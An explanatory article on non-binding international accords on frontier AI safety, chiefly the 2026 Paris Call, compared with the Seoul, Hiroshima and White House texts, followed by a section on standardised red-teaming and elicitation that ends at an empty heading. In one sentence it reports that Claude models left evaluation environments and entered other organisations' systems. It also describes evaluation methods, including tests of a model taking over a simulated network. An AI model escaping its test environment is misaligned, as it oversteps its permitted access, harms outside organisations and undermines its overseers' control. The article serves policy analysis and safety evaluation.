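# Non-binding international accords on frontier AI safety: what they commit parties to, and whether they favour incumbents

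## What are these accords, and why are they not treaties?

Non-binding international accords on frontier AI safety are texts in which governments, companies and other organisations make promises, which no one can enforce in court, to handle the most advanced AI models with care. International lawyers call such texts soft law. The first of these accords date from 2023. Signatories have promised, for instance, to test models for dangerous abilities and to share information about serious incidents.

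The most recent accord is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting of about 50 people that day, many by video. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026) lists the attendees, citing the French presidency's communiqué: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US Treasury secretary, officials from the United Nations and the OECD, and executives of seven AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the executives. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the list included no official representative of the European Union, which writes the AI rules that bind France, Finland and the Netherlands.

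The two published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the declaration, names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society bodies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later and dated 10 November 2026, is the one to go by because it is more recent. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries, and omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

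It is uncertain whether the three additional countries signed. The nine countries on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended, so the Dutch ministry may have counted attendance as signature. The British Prime Minister's Office said in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) that the prime minister had joined a call, and Jiji Press likewise reported in *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* that the Japanese prime minister took part online. However, Canada warned that its list was still changing, and its text lacks the word "verification", which appears in both the French and Dutch versions, so Canada probably posted an earlier draft.

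The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was on the call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The text remains open to new signatories.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level rises as models improve, and the Paris Call uses the term without defining it. The companies that signed a set of commitments in Seoul in 2024 defined a frontier model relative to others, as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. The European Union's AI Act, a binding regional law, instead uses a numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

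Developers of frontier models usually publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, which levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches them. Some also publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. No one can recall such an open-weight model once it is released.

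An incumbent is a company that already leads the market for frontier models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Critics suspect that accords like the Paris Call favour incumbents, who can afford the tests and get to help shape the rules. The list of signatories doesn't settle the matter. Google did not sign, which would be surprising if signing brought a large advantage, while Synthesia, which makes video avatars and is far from the frontier, did. But a company can benefit from an accord it didn't sign if governments later impose the same rules on everyone, and a small company may sign because its name then appears next to Microsoft's.

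### From Hiroshima to Paris

The Paris Call came after three years of similar texts and meetings.

- October 2023: the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union, with the United States and China among them, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. No company signed.
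- May 2024: sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish safety frameworks.
- February 2025: 58 countries signed a statement on open and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. China signed, as the list from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada shows. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Safety had slipped down the agenda by then, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accused the summit of "boosterism".
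- February 2026: India hosted the next summit in the series, in New Delhi.
- June 2026: political leaders met the heads of AI companies on the margins of the G7 summit in Évian, France.
- July 2026: 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed and that will have its seat in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).
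- 23 September 2026: the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, which the preamble of the Paris Call counts, with Hiroshima, Seoul and Évian, as groundwork.
- 9 November 2026: the Paris Call.

The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to gather company commitments to an international response. Sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul, so this can be true only in the narrow sense that governments and companies now made their promises in one document.

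The signatories vary considerably from one text to the next. China signed at Bletchley and at the 2025 summit but did not sign the Paris Call. The United Kingdom did not sign at the 2025 summit but, if the Dutch list is right, signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed in Seoul but not in 2026. Countries that stay out at first may also join later. The United States joined an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, three years after Macron launched it in 2018.

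### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, held a summit in Washington in late September 2026. Afterwards, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in its own account, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

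An incident channel is a modest measure that doesn't require either side to slow its research or show anyone a model. If an AI system attacks a power grid, for example, and the victim cannot tell an accident from an act of war, a prompt message from the other side may keep the two from escalating. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed the channel in September, but it was still not operational by mid-November, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. In the meantime, the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

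Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. But when Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes, he gave no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a shift for Trump, who had said in September, more or less, that he was the only guardrail AI needs.

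The more definite result concerns weapons. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times, Bessent said that both presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major operations on its own. The Chinese version is looser, at least as relayed by Rediff in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a proposal rather than an agreement. Nine days after the meeting, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. The reports of Trump's and Bessent's remarks also do not mention the incident channel having opened.

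### Why governments choose soft law

The standard account is *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal. They call an agreement hard if it legally binds the parties, states precisely what they must do and gives a third party, such as a court, the authority to interpret and apply it. An agreement is softer the weaker it is on any of these, so a text can be precise and still not bind. The Paris Call is soft on all three. It creates no legal obligation, its wording is loose (developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"), and no court or secretariat decides what it means.

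Abbott and Snidal think that states often have good reasons to prefer non-binding agreements. One is speed. A government's lawyers fight over every clause of a treaty because other states can hold the government to its exact wording, and parliaments then have to ratify the result. (In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent.) The Council of Europe produced a binding convention on AI, but formal negotiations took about two years, and the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than with frontier models in particular. By contrast, Jiji Press reported that, according to the Japanese government's spokesman, France gave notice of the Paris Call meeting only in the second half of the week before. Officials must have started on the draft earlier, but states do not convene treaty conferences at a few days' notice.

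Treaties also carry what Abbott and Snidal call sovereignty costs, the loss of autonomy when a state lets others limit what it may do. They expect these to be high where national security is at stake, and governments increasingly regard frontier AI as a security matter. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States leads China by at least a year and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". A government that reasons this way will not sign a treaty that sends foreign inspectors into its laboratories, but it might sign a text that it can drop at will. A state typically has to give formal notice and wait before it can leave a treaty, whereas it can leave a non-binding accord without doing anything. As the changing lists show, it can also skip the next one.

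Companies can also join soft-law accords. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties work, defines a treaty as an agreement between states, so OpenAI cannot be party to one. Yet OpenAI and a few other companies build the models, run most of the tests and learn of dangerous results before any ministry does. A treaty could bind them only through national laws that each member state would have to pass. In Paris they signed for themselves. Their participation makes the accords practical, but it is uncomfortable for anyone worried that the accords favour incumbents.

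Finally, nobody knows exactly what a good rule would require. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that his government's AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. If the experts are unsure even of that, it is risky to write a particular test or capability limit into a treaty that takes years to amend. Abbott and Snidal see soft law as a way for states to learn about a problem before they bind themselves.

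Governments surely sign such accords partly because the texts mean nothing. Ministers get publicity, companies get some goodwill, and nobody changes their plans. But this doesn't easily explain why the United States and the United Kingdom turned down the Paris statement of 2025, which bound them to nothing. The Brussels Times, in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, reports that Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation and the British government cited the national interest. Perhaps they were only appealing to audiences at home, but the simpler reading is that they expected a signature to matter later, in domestic politics or in the drafting of laws.

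Promises made under soft law are less credible than those made under hard law. Suppose two rival developers both promise to hold back a model until outside experts have tested it. Testing takes time, and the first to release wins customers. Each would accept the delay if it could count on the other to do the same, but neither can sue if the other cheats, and without outside inspection neither may find out. So each has some reason to doubt the other's promise and to keep its own only partly. Hard law helps by adding legal penalties for breaking a promise. Under a non-binding accord the main penalty is embarrassment, which works better on a company that trades on its reputation for safety than on one that doesn't.

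Observers immediately questioned how the Paris Call would be enforced. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how much they could achieve without the United States and China. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth. Both complaints are fair, but they conflict. Enforcement provisions would make the Paris Call more credible among its signatories, but fewer parties would probably have signed it.

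Burnham will face the same choice next. The United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members, including the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI at a summit that November. A compact can be either binding or non-binding.

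## What do governments and companies promise?

No court can enforce these texts, but their wording still matters because it determines what critics can later accuse a signatory of breaking. If a developer commits to building a shutdown mechanism and has built nothing two years later, anyone can point out that it has broken its word. If it had only recognised the importance of shutdown mechanisms, it could fail to build one without breaking any commitment.

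The verbs in the Paris Call, in the version on Government.nl, range from strong to weak. "Commit to" and "agree to" are the strongest, while "recognize" and "acknowledge" only express an opinion, and "could" expresses a possibility. A phrase like "where appropriate" can weaken even a strong verb, because the party that made the promise usually decides what is appropriate. It also matters who makes the promise. Some sentences concern only governments (here "policy makers"), some only developers, and some begin with "we", which leaves open who has to do the work.

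In the preamble, the signatories call for quick and concrete progress on verification, transparency, risk management and incident reporting, but they make no promises there, and none of the promises that follow has a date. In the preamble they also credit earlier efforts, including a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than twenty countries made on 21 September 2026. If so, France is crediting a text that, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, it declined to sign.

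The Paris Call doesn't define "frontier model", so a developer that dislikes a promise can say its model isn't one. That claim would be absurd from OpenAI, but it might well be true of Synthesia or Black Forest Labs, and then it is unclear what they have signed up to. The text also never mentions training data.

### A common framework for evaluation

In the first of the three commitments, governments, researchers and developers are jointly "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want the framework to concentrate on misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models acting on their own in ways that nobody intended, up to the point where people lose control of them.

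The framework wouldn't have to start from nothing, because the signatories expect help from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on testing AI. This group grew out of an earlier network of AI safety institutes. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) describes the 2024 agreement by ten countries and the European Union to create that earlier network.

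Because the signatories share this promise, it is hard for any one of them to break it. If there is no common framework in 2028, OpenAI and the governments can blame each other. The text doesn't assign anyone to write a first draft. Because the framework is to build on existing ones, each signatory can present whatever it already does as its contribution.

The signatories also "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a shared repository that the public can consult. This is the firmest of the joint promises, because an outsider can check whether the repository exists. The repository "could encompass" protocols for red-teaming (testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously or help with harm), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. None of these is required, so a repository with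 only a few benchmark scores would fulfil the promise.

The signatories haven't agreed on who decides which results are "non-sensitive", so presumably whoever ran the test does. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen would be dangerous. But a company might also regard a result as sensitive because it is embarrassing, or because a competitor could learn from it.

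### Responsibility and accountability

The second commitment begins with the strictest sentence in the text. Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation.

How much this promise adds depends on where a company operates. The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models, so Mistral AI is promising to do what it must do anyway. Where the authorities have set no standards, companies have nothing to comply with. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the United States, whose government didn't sign the Paris Call and whose president wants AI companies to police themselves. European rules apply to them when they sell in Europe, with or without the Paris Call.

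Governments themselves promise little here. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but they do not promise to draft any. They say such laws are needed to protect those affected and to give AI companies legal certainty.

Developers promise more. They commit, without the qualifier "where appropriate", to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. But a company cannot disclose a risk it hasn't looked for, and the wording does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so a confidential report to a ministry might be enough.

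They also commit to implementing fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model. This is the promise the press noticed, and it is a fairly good one. It covers training and internal use, which matters because several recent accidents happened before any customer was involved. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models left evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents.

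Developers promise to have a mechanism, but do not commit to using it in any particular circumstances. The examples in brackets include "restrictions" as well as pauses and shutdowns, so a company could argue that the ability to restrict a model is enough. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that someone strips the safeguards from a model, but they do not promise to do anything about it.

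The wording on red-teaming is relatively weak. Developers "recognize the importance" of internal governance that includes rigorous internal red-teaming, continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities, and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, which they could do for years without finishing.

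### The clause on independent evaluators

The most heavily qualified promise in the Paris Call is about outside testing of models. Developers commit to "support" evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

A developer that is about to release a new model and would prefer to avoid close scrutiny can go through the clause as follows.

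- "Where appropriate": the developer decides that outside evaluation isn't appropriate this time, say because the model is a modest update of the last one.
- "Proportionate to the risk": its own tests show a low risk, so it concludes that a brief evaluation will do. This is circular. One reason to bring in outsiders is to find out whether the developer has estimated the risk correctly.
- "Support": an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do will typically ask for a version without safeguards, and for plenty of time. The developer offers the ordinary public version for a few days. It has supported an evaluation.
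- "Qualified independent evaluators": the Paris Call doesn't establish anyone to certify evaluators, so the developer can reject a critical one as unqualified and pick another. Whether an evaluator whom the developer pays is still independent is also left open.
- "Consistent with existing practices and arrangements": the drafters probably wanted to protect agreements that some companies already have with government institutes. But a company that has no such agreement can read the phrase as permission to go on without one.

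The clause also doesn't require the evaluation to happen before release, or require the developer to publish the results or hold the model back if they are bad. A developer could therefore refuse early access, refuse to share the version without safeguards, turn away a particular evaluator, keep the findings to itself and release on schedule, and still honour the clause.

A company couldn't quite refuse all outside evaluation. If it disclosed, as it has promised to, that its model can help people make biological weapons, then turning away outside evaluators for all its models would not fit any sensible reading of "appropriate".

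Some of the qualifiers are reasonable. Testing Synthesia's video avatars for their usefulness in making nerve gas would be pointless, and proportionality spares the company the expense. The loose wording therefore protects small developers. But it is at least as useful to a large developer that wants to avoid scrutiny, and large developers have the models that outsiders most need to examine.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with the commitment's strict opening sentence, which mentions third-party evaluation without "where appropriate". When two provisions conflict, lawyers usually follow the more specific one. Here that would be the one with the qualifiers, which a company would surely choose too.

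The hosts of the Paris Call described its commitments as stronger than they are in the text. In the French presidency's communiqué, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers commit to facilitate evaluation by qualified independent experts, without the conditions that the text attaches. They also commit to disclose risks "publicly", a word that is not in the clause, and governments commit to clarify liability, although the text only has them recognise a need to do so. Macron went further on X, writing that "we secured commitments from everyone" on better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). However, the US government made no commitments, though its Treasury secretary took part.

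Companies can accept firmer language when they want to. ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026) reports that in the same week Macron announced a separate charter on children and AI, under which OpenAI and Anthropic would submit models to independent evaluation and audits before making them available to minors. This is Macron's summary, and his summaries tend to be generous, but the Paris Call doesn't include any audit before release.

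### Information sharing and early warning

All three groups also share the third commitment, which covers information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They call rapid alert systems "essential" but do not promise to build any.

The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, so that they classify incidents in the same way and promptly share information about the serious ones. They have in mind cyber incidents, failures of control over AI systems and early signs of serious harm. The information may pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. The signatories also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they don't promise to create one, or quite promise to explore the question.

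If a signatory's model broke out of a test environment and the company told nobody for six months, the company would plainly be going against the spirit of the commitment, but it would be hard to identify which sentence it had broken. There is no deadline for reports and no designated recipient, and the parties have yet to agree on which incidents are serious. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their testing incidents before the Paris Call existed, and Meta has not signed it. For incidents that a company would rather hide, the new text adds little beyond moral pressure.

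The commitment ends with the only firm promise that governments make alone. They "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers with reasonable grounds, including employees, can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. An observer can check in a year whether Norway or Canada has such a channel.

An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could perhaps send a report to Paris, but a French promise would do little to stop her American employer from dismissing her. She would depend on American law for protection, and the United States is not a signatory. The promise is worth more to employees of Mistral AI in Paris or Cohere in Canada.

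### What the companies promised in Seoul

Five of the nine companies on the Dutch list (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. These include a commitment much tougher than anything in the Paris Call. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company has to set risk thresholds (levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it), explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It then has to check whether its models have crossed a threshold or are getting close, describe how it will keep the risk down, and set out what it will do if that fails. If nothing keeps the risk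 below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company declares it intolerable for its model to give an untrained person real help with a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model does this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters and tests again. If the model no longer gives such help, the company may release it. If people can still get round every safeguard the company tries, it must not release the model. If the model is too dangerous even to exist, for example because the company can't protect it from thieves, the company must stop developing it.

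That promise is definite enough for a signatory to break. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. The signatories also noted that their approaches "may evolve", and said they would publish any update with reasons. So a company about to cross a threshold can move it, explain why, and still technically comply with what it signed.

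The promises about outsiders also leave companies room for discretion. The companies agreed to implement current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, which is stronger than the corresponding line in the Paris Call. But when they assess risks, they need to consider the results of independent evaluators only "as appropriate". They must also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in the process, so a company that involves none of them can keep its promise by saying so on its website. Companies can also withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree, although they should then share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

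The Paris Call names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, so it doesn't cancel them. For the five companies that signed both, the two can charitably be read together, with thresholds from Seoul and shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels and a public repository from Paris. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia were not among the sixteen companies in Seoul, and the Paris Call doesn't ask them to set a threshold.

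### The Hiroshima code and the New Delhi commitments

The Hiroshima Process code of conduct of 2023 is broader and vaguer. It is voluntary guidance, so it mostly describes what developers "should" do.

Several of the code's eleven actions concern risk. Developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external tests. They should also watch for vulnerabilities and misuse once a model is in use, and adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management. Other actions call for developers to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, work towards sharing information about incidents, secure their systems against theft and attack, and help users recognise AI-generated content where technically feasible. Three actions concern priorities more than conduct: safety research, the use of AI for problems such as climate change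 and disease, and international technical standards. Under the last action, developers should take appropriate measures over the data that goes into a model and protect personal data and intellectual property. This makes the code the only one of the three international texts to deal with training data.

The code contains no thresholds and no point at which a developer has to stop. A company could follow all eleven actions, find that its model is extremely dangerous, report this publicly and still release it, although that would perhaps stretch the meaning of "appropriate" in the code.

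The companies' commitments in New Delhi in February 2026 have even less to do with severe risks. Companies agreed to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, which should help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. These are sensible aims, but the comparison below has no column for these commitments because they barely address the matters it covers.

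### The White House accord as a national comparison

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a national text, though the companies that signed it sell their models worldwide. President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call.

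According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. For example, a company may want to know at once if a model in training tries to break into an outside computer system.

1. The company installs internal controls, in this case a monitor that raises an alarm. The controls should cover the model's capabilities and alignment, with cyber, biological and chemical risks among them, and should make sure that models don't hack into systems.
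2. A separate internal team checks that the alarm really goes off, and that somebody fixes it if it doesn't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Banks organise their risk controls in a broadly similar way. The accord looks firmer than the Paris Call on outside scrutiny, because it makes the external auditor one of the layers, while the Paris Call only asks for support for outside evaluation where appropriate. But the auditor only checks whether the company's controls work as intended, whereas the evaluators described in the Paris Call examine the model itself. A company with very permissive limits could pass the audit if its controls were excellent. The reports also go to the company's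 own board, and Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't mention any duty to publish them or show them to a government.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories acknowledged that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

### The texts side by side

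The table compares the Paris Call with the other texts. "None reported" means that Infosecurity Magazine's account of the White House accord mentions no such promise.

| | Paris Call (2026) | Seoul commitments (2024) | Hiroshima code (2023) | White House accord (2026, national) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | None | Each company sets its own and stops if it can't stay below them | None | None reported |
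| Red-teaming | Developers "recognize the importance" of internal red-teaming; the repository "could" include protocols | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | One recommended method among several | None reported |
| Outside evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate" | Companies consider results "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Independent external testing, as guidance | External auditor or evaluator checks the controls |
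| Training data | None | None | Appropriate measures on data; protection of personal data and intellectual property | None reported |
| Incident reporting | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | Companies work toward information sharing | Developers work towards sharing and reporting | Internal and external auditors report to a board committee; no outside reporting mentioned |
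| Shutdown | Developers commit to have mechanisms, within their control | No mechanism, but a duty not to develop or deploy above a threshold | None | None reported |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer confidential channels | None | None | None reported |
| Deadline | None | Safety framework due by February 2025 | None | None reported |
| Definition of frontier model | None | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | None; refers to the most advanced AI systems | None reported |
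| Enforcement | None of its own; relies on national authorities where they have standards | None; companies report publicly | None | No new legal duties; board committee oversees fixes |

The Paris Call is less strict than the earlier Seoul text on thresholds, deadlines and definitions. This may be partly because governments as well as companies signed it. A company can set a threshold for its own models in a document it writes itself, but a threshold in a joint text would need the consent of nine governments and nine companies with quite different models.

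### The missing risk limits

CeSIA, an independent non-profit in Paris that works on preventing major AI risks, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc's report links this criticism to the Call's lack of shared risk limits.

In September 2025, CeSIA helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which shows fairly clearly what it wants instead. The campaign's supporters urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. These would build on the companies' voluntary commitments and hold all providers of advanced AI to "shared thresholds".

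Shared thresholds would remove a penalty for caution that can arise when companies set their own. Suppose one company refuses to release any model that helps amateurs with biological weapons, while a rival withholds only models that help experts invent new ones. If each develops a model that helps amateurs reproduce a known pathogen, the first company holds its model back and the second sells its own. The first company then loses customers to a rival that broke no promise, and its restraint has made the public no safer.

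A shared limit would constrain the market leaders first, since they are normally the first to build a model with any given dangerous ability. So the absence of shared limits, if anything, favours incumbents. Shared limits could favour incumbents later, once a leader has paid for safeguards that keep its models below the limit, because the same limit would then be an obstacle for companies that are still catching up.

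At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union set themselves the aim of developing shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, and intended to have proposals ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, Freshfields reported at the time. The thresholds were meant for models that help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, for instance, or that evade human oversight. Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were among the 27. All five are also on the Dutch list of signatories of the Paris Call, but the Call doesn't mention thresholds.

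Neither Macron's statement on X nor the communiqué addresses CeSIA's objection. Macron came closest to answering it before CeSIA had raised it, in an interview with the newspaper Les Echos that was mostly about children. He said that France would pursue European regulation and press the Americans, the Canadians and others to follow, and that this was the beginning of regulation for frontier AI. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) covers the interview. On this view, the Paris Call is a first step, and it is unfair to criticise it for not being the final one.

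Other signatories may not want shared limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. AI safety groups are also divided. LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation, and SaferAI signed the declaration, so they presumably thought it worth having even without limits.

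The best case for the first-step view is that common tests have to come before common limits. A rule against models that give "significant help" with a biological weapon is of little use until people agree on how to measure that help, because two laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The common evaluation framework in the first commitment could provide that measure. But the signatories set no deadline for finishing it, whereas the red lines campaign wanted enforceable limits within eight weeks of the signing.

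## What would standardised red-teaming involve?

Two laboratories that test the same model for the same danger should get roughly the same answer. At present their answers might well differ substantially, because each laboratory makes many small decisions during testing that no international rule settles. A standard would fix some of these decisions in advance and require testers to disclose the rest.

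Standardised red-teaming would first have to test a model's dangerous capabilities separately from its safeguards. A model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack has good safeguards, but it may still be highly capable of carrying one out, which would matter as soon as someone stole it or found a way round the refusals. A tester who counts each refusal as evidence that the model can't carry out the attack will conclude that it is harmless.

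### From a threat to a test

The tester first has to choose a specific threat. "Cyberattacks" is too vague, because a professional criminal who wants to save time needs different help from a teenager who has never attacked anything. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose a fairly specific threat for the test it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which someone who already has access to a company's network directs an AI model to take over the rest of it. A standard would have to state the attacker's skill, starting point and goal. Government testers have not agreed on how much of this detail is necessary. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not decided by February 2026 whether evaluations should use a "risk model", a theory of how the ability in question would lead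 to real harm.

Then the tester turns the threat into tasks. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a full takeover takes 32 steps and an estimated 20 hours for a human. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, so UK AISI said it couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended company. A standard would have to specify how realistic the target must be and require enough hard tasks, which are slow to build. UK AISI also has a collection of shorter cyber tasks, but its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of the collection and relied on estimates for the rest.

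The tester and the developer also have to agree on which version of the model to test. A company saves many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and may serve the released one in a compressed form that performs worse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that part of the public argument about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview arose because people had tested different versions of it. A standard would require testers to name the exact version, and would have to define how large an update requires new tests.

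It should probably also require tests both with and without the model's safeguards. When METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final version and a "railfree" one, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). OpenAI also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

Careless testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. The tester may give the model ambiguous instructions, or leave out a tool that any real attacker would give it. To avoid this, evaluators adjust the instructions, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can, a process they call elicitation.

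Evaluators may keep adjusting until the score looks right on the tasks that count towards the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the group of government bodies whose help the Paris Call signatories expect, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators make their adjustments on 70 to 80% of the tasks and don't look at the rest until the final run.

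Giving every model the same instructions and budget makes the scores comparable, but a model that the instructions don't suit will look weaker than it is. Testers who tailor everything to each model learn more about the worst it can do, but less about which model is more dangerous. NAAIMES says scoring should always be the same, but how far the instructions may differ should depend on the test's purpose.

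Test results depend heavily on the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It says this understates what the models can do, but without the limit the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. On the simulated network it allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. A well-funded attacker won't be bound by such limits, so a sensible standard would ask for one run with a fixed budget, to compare models, and another with a generous one, to assess safety.

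### How many attempts are enough?

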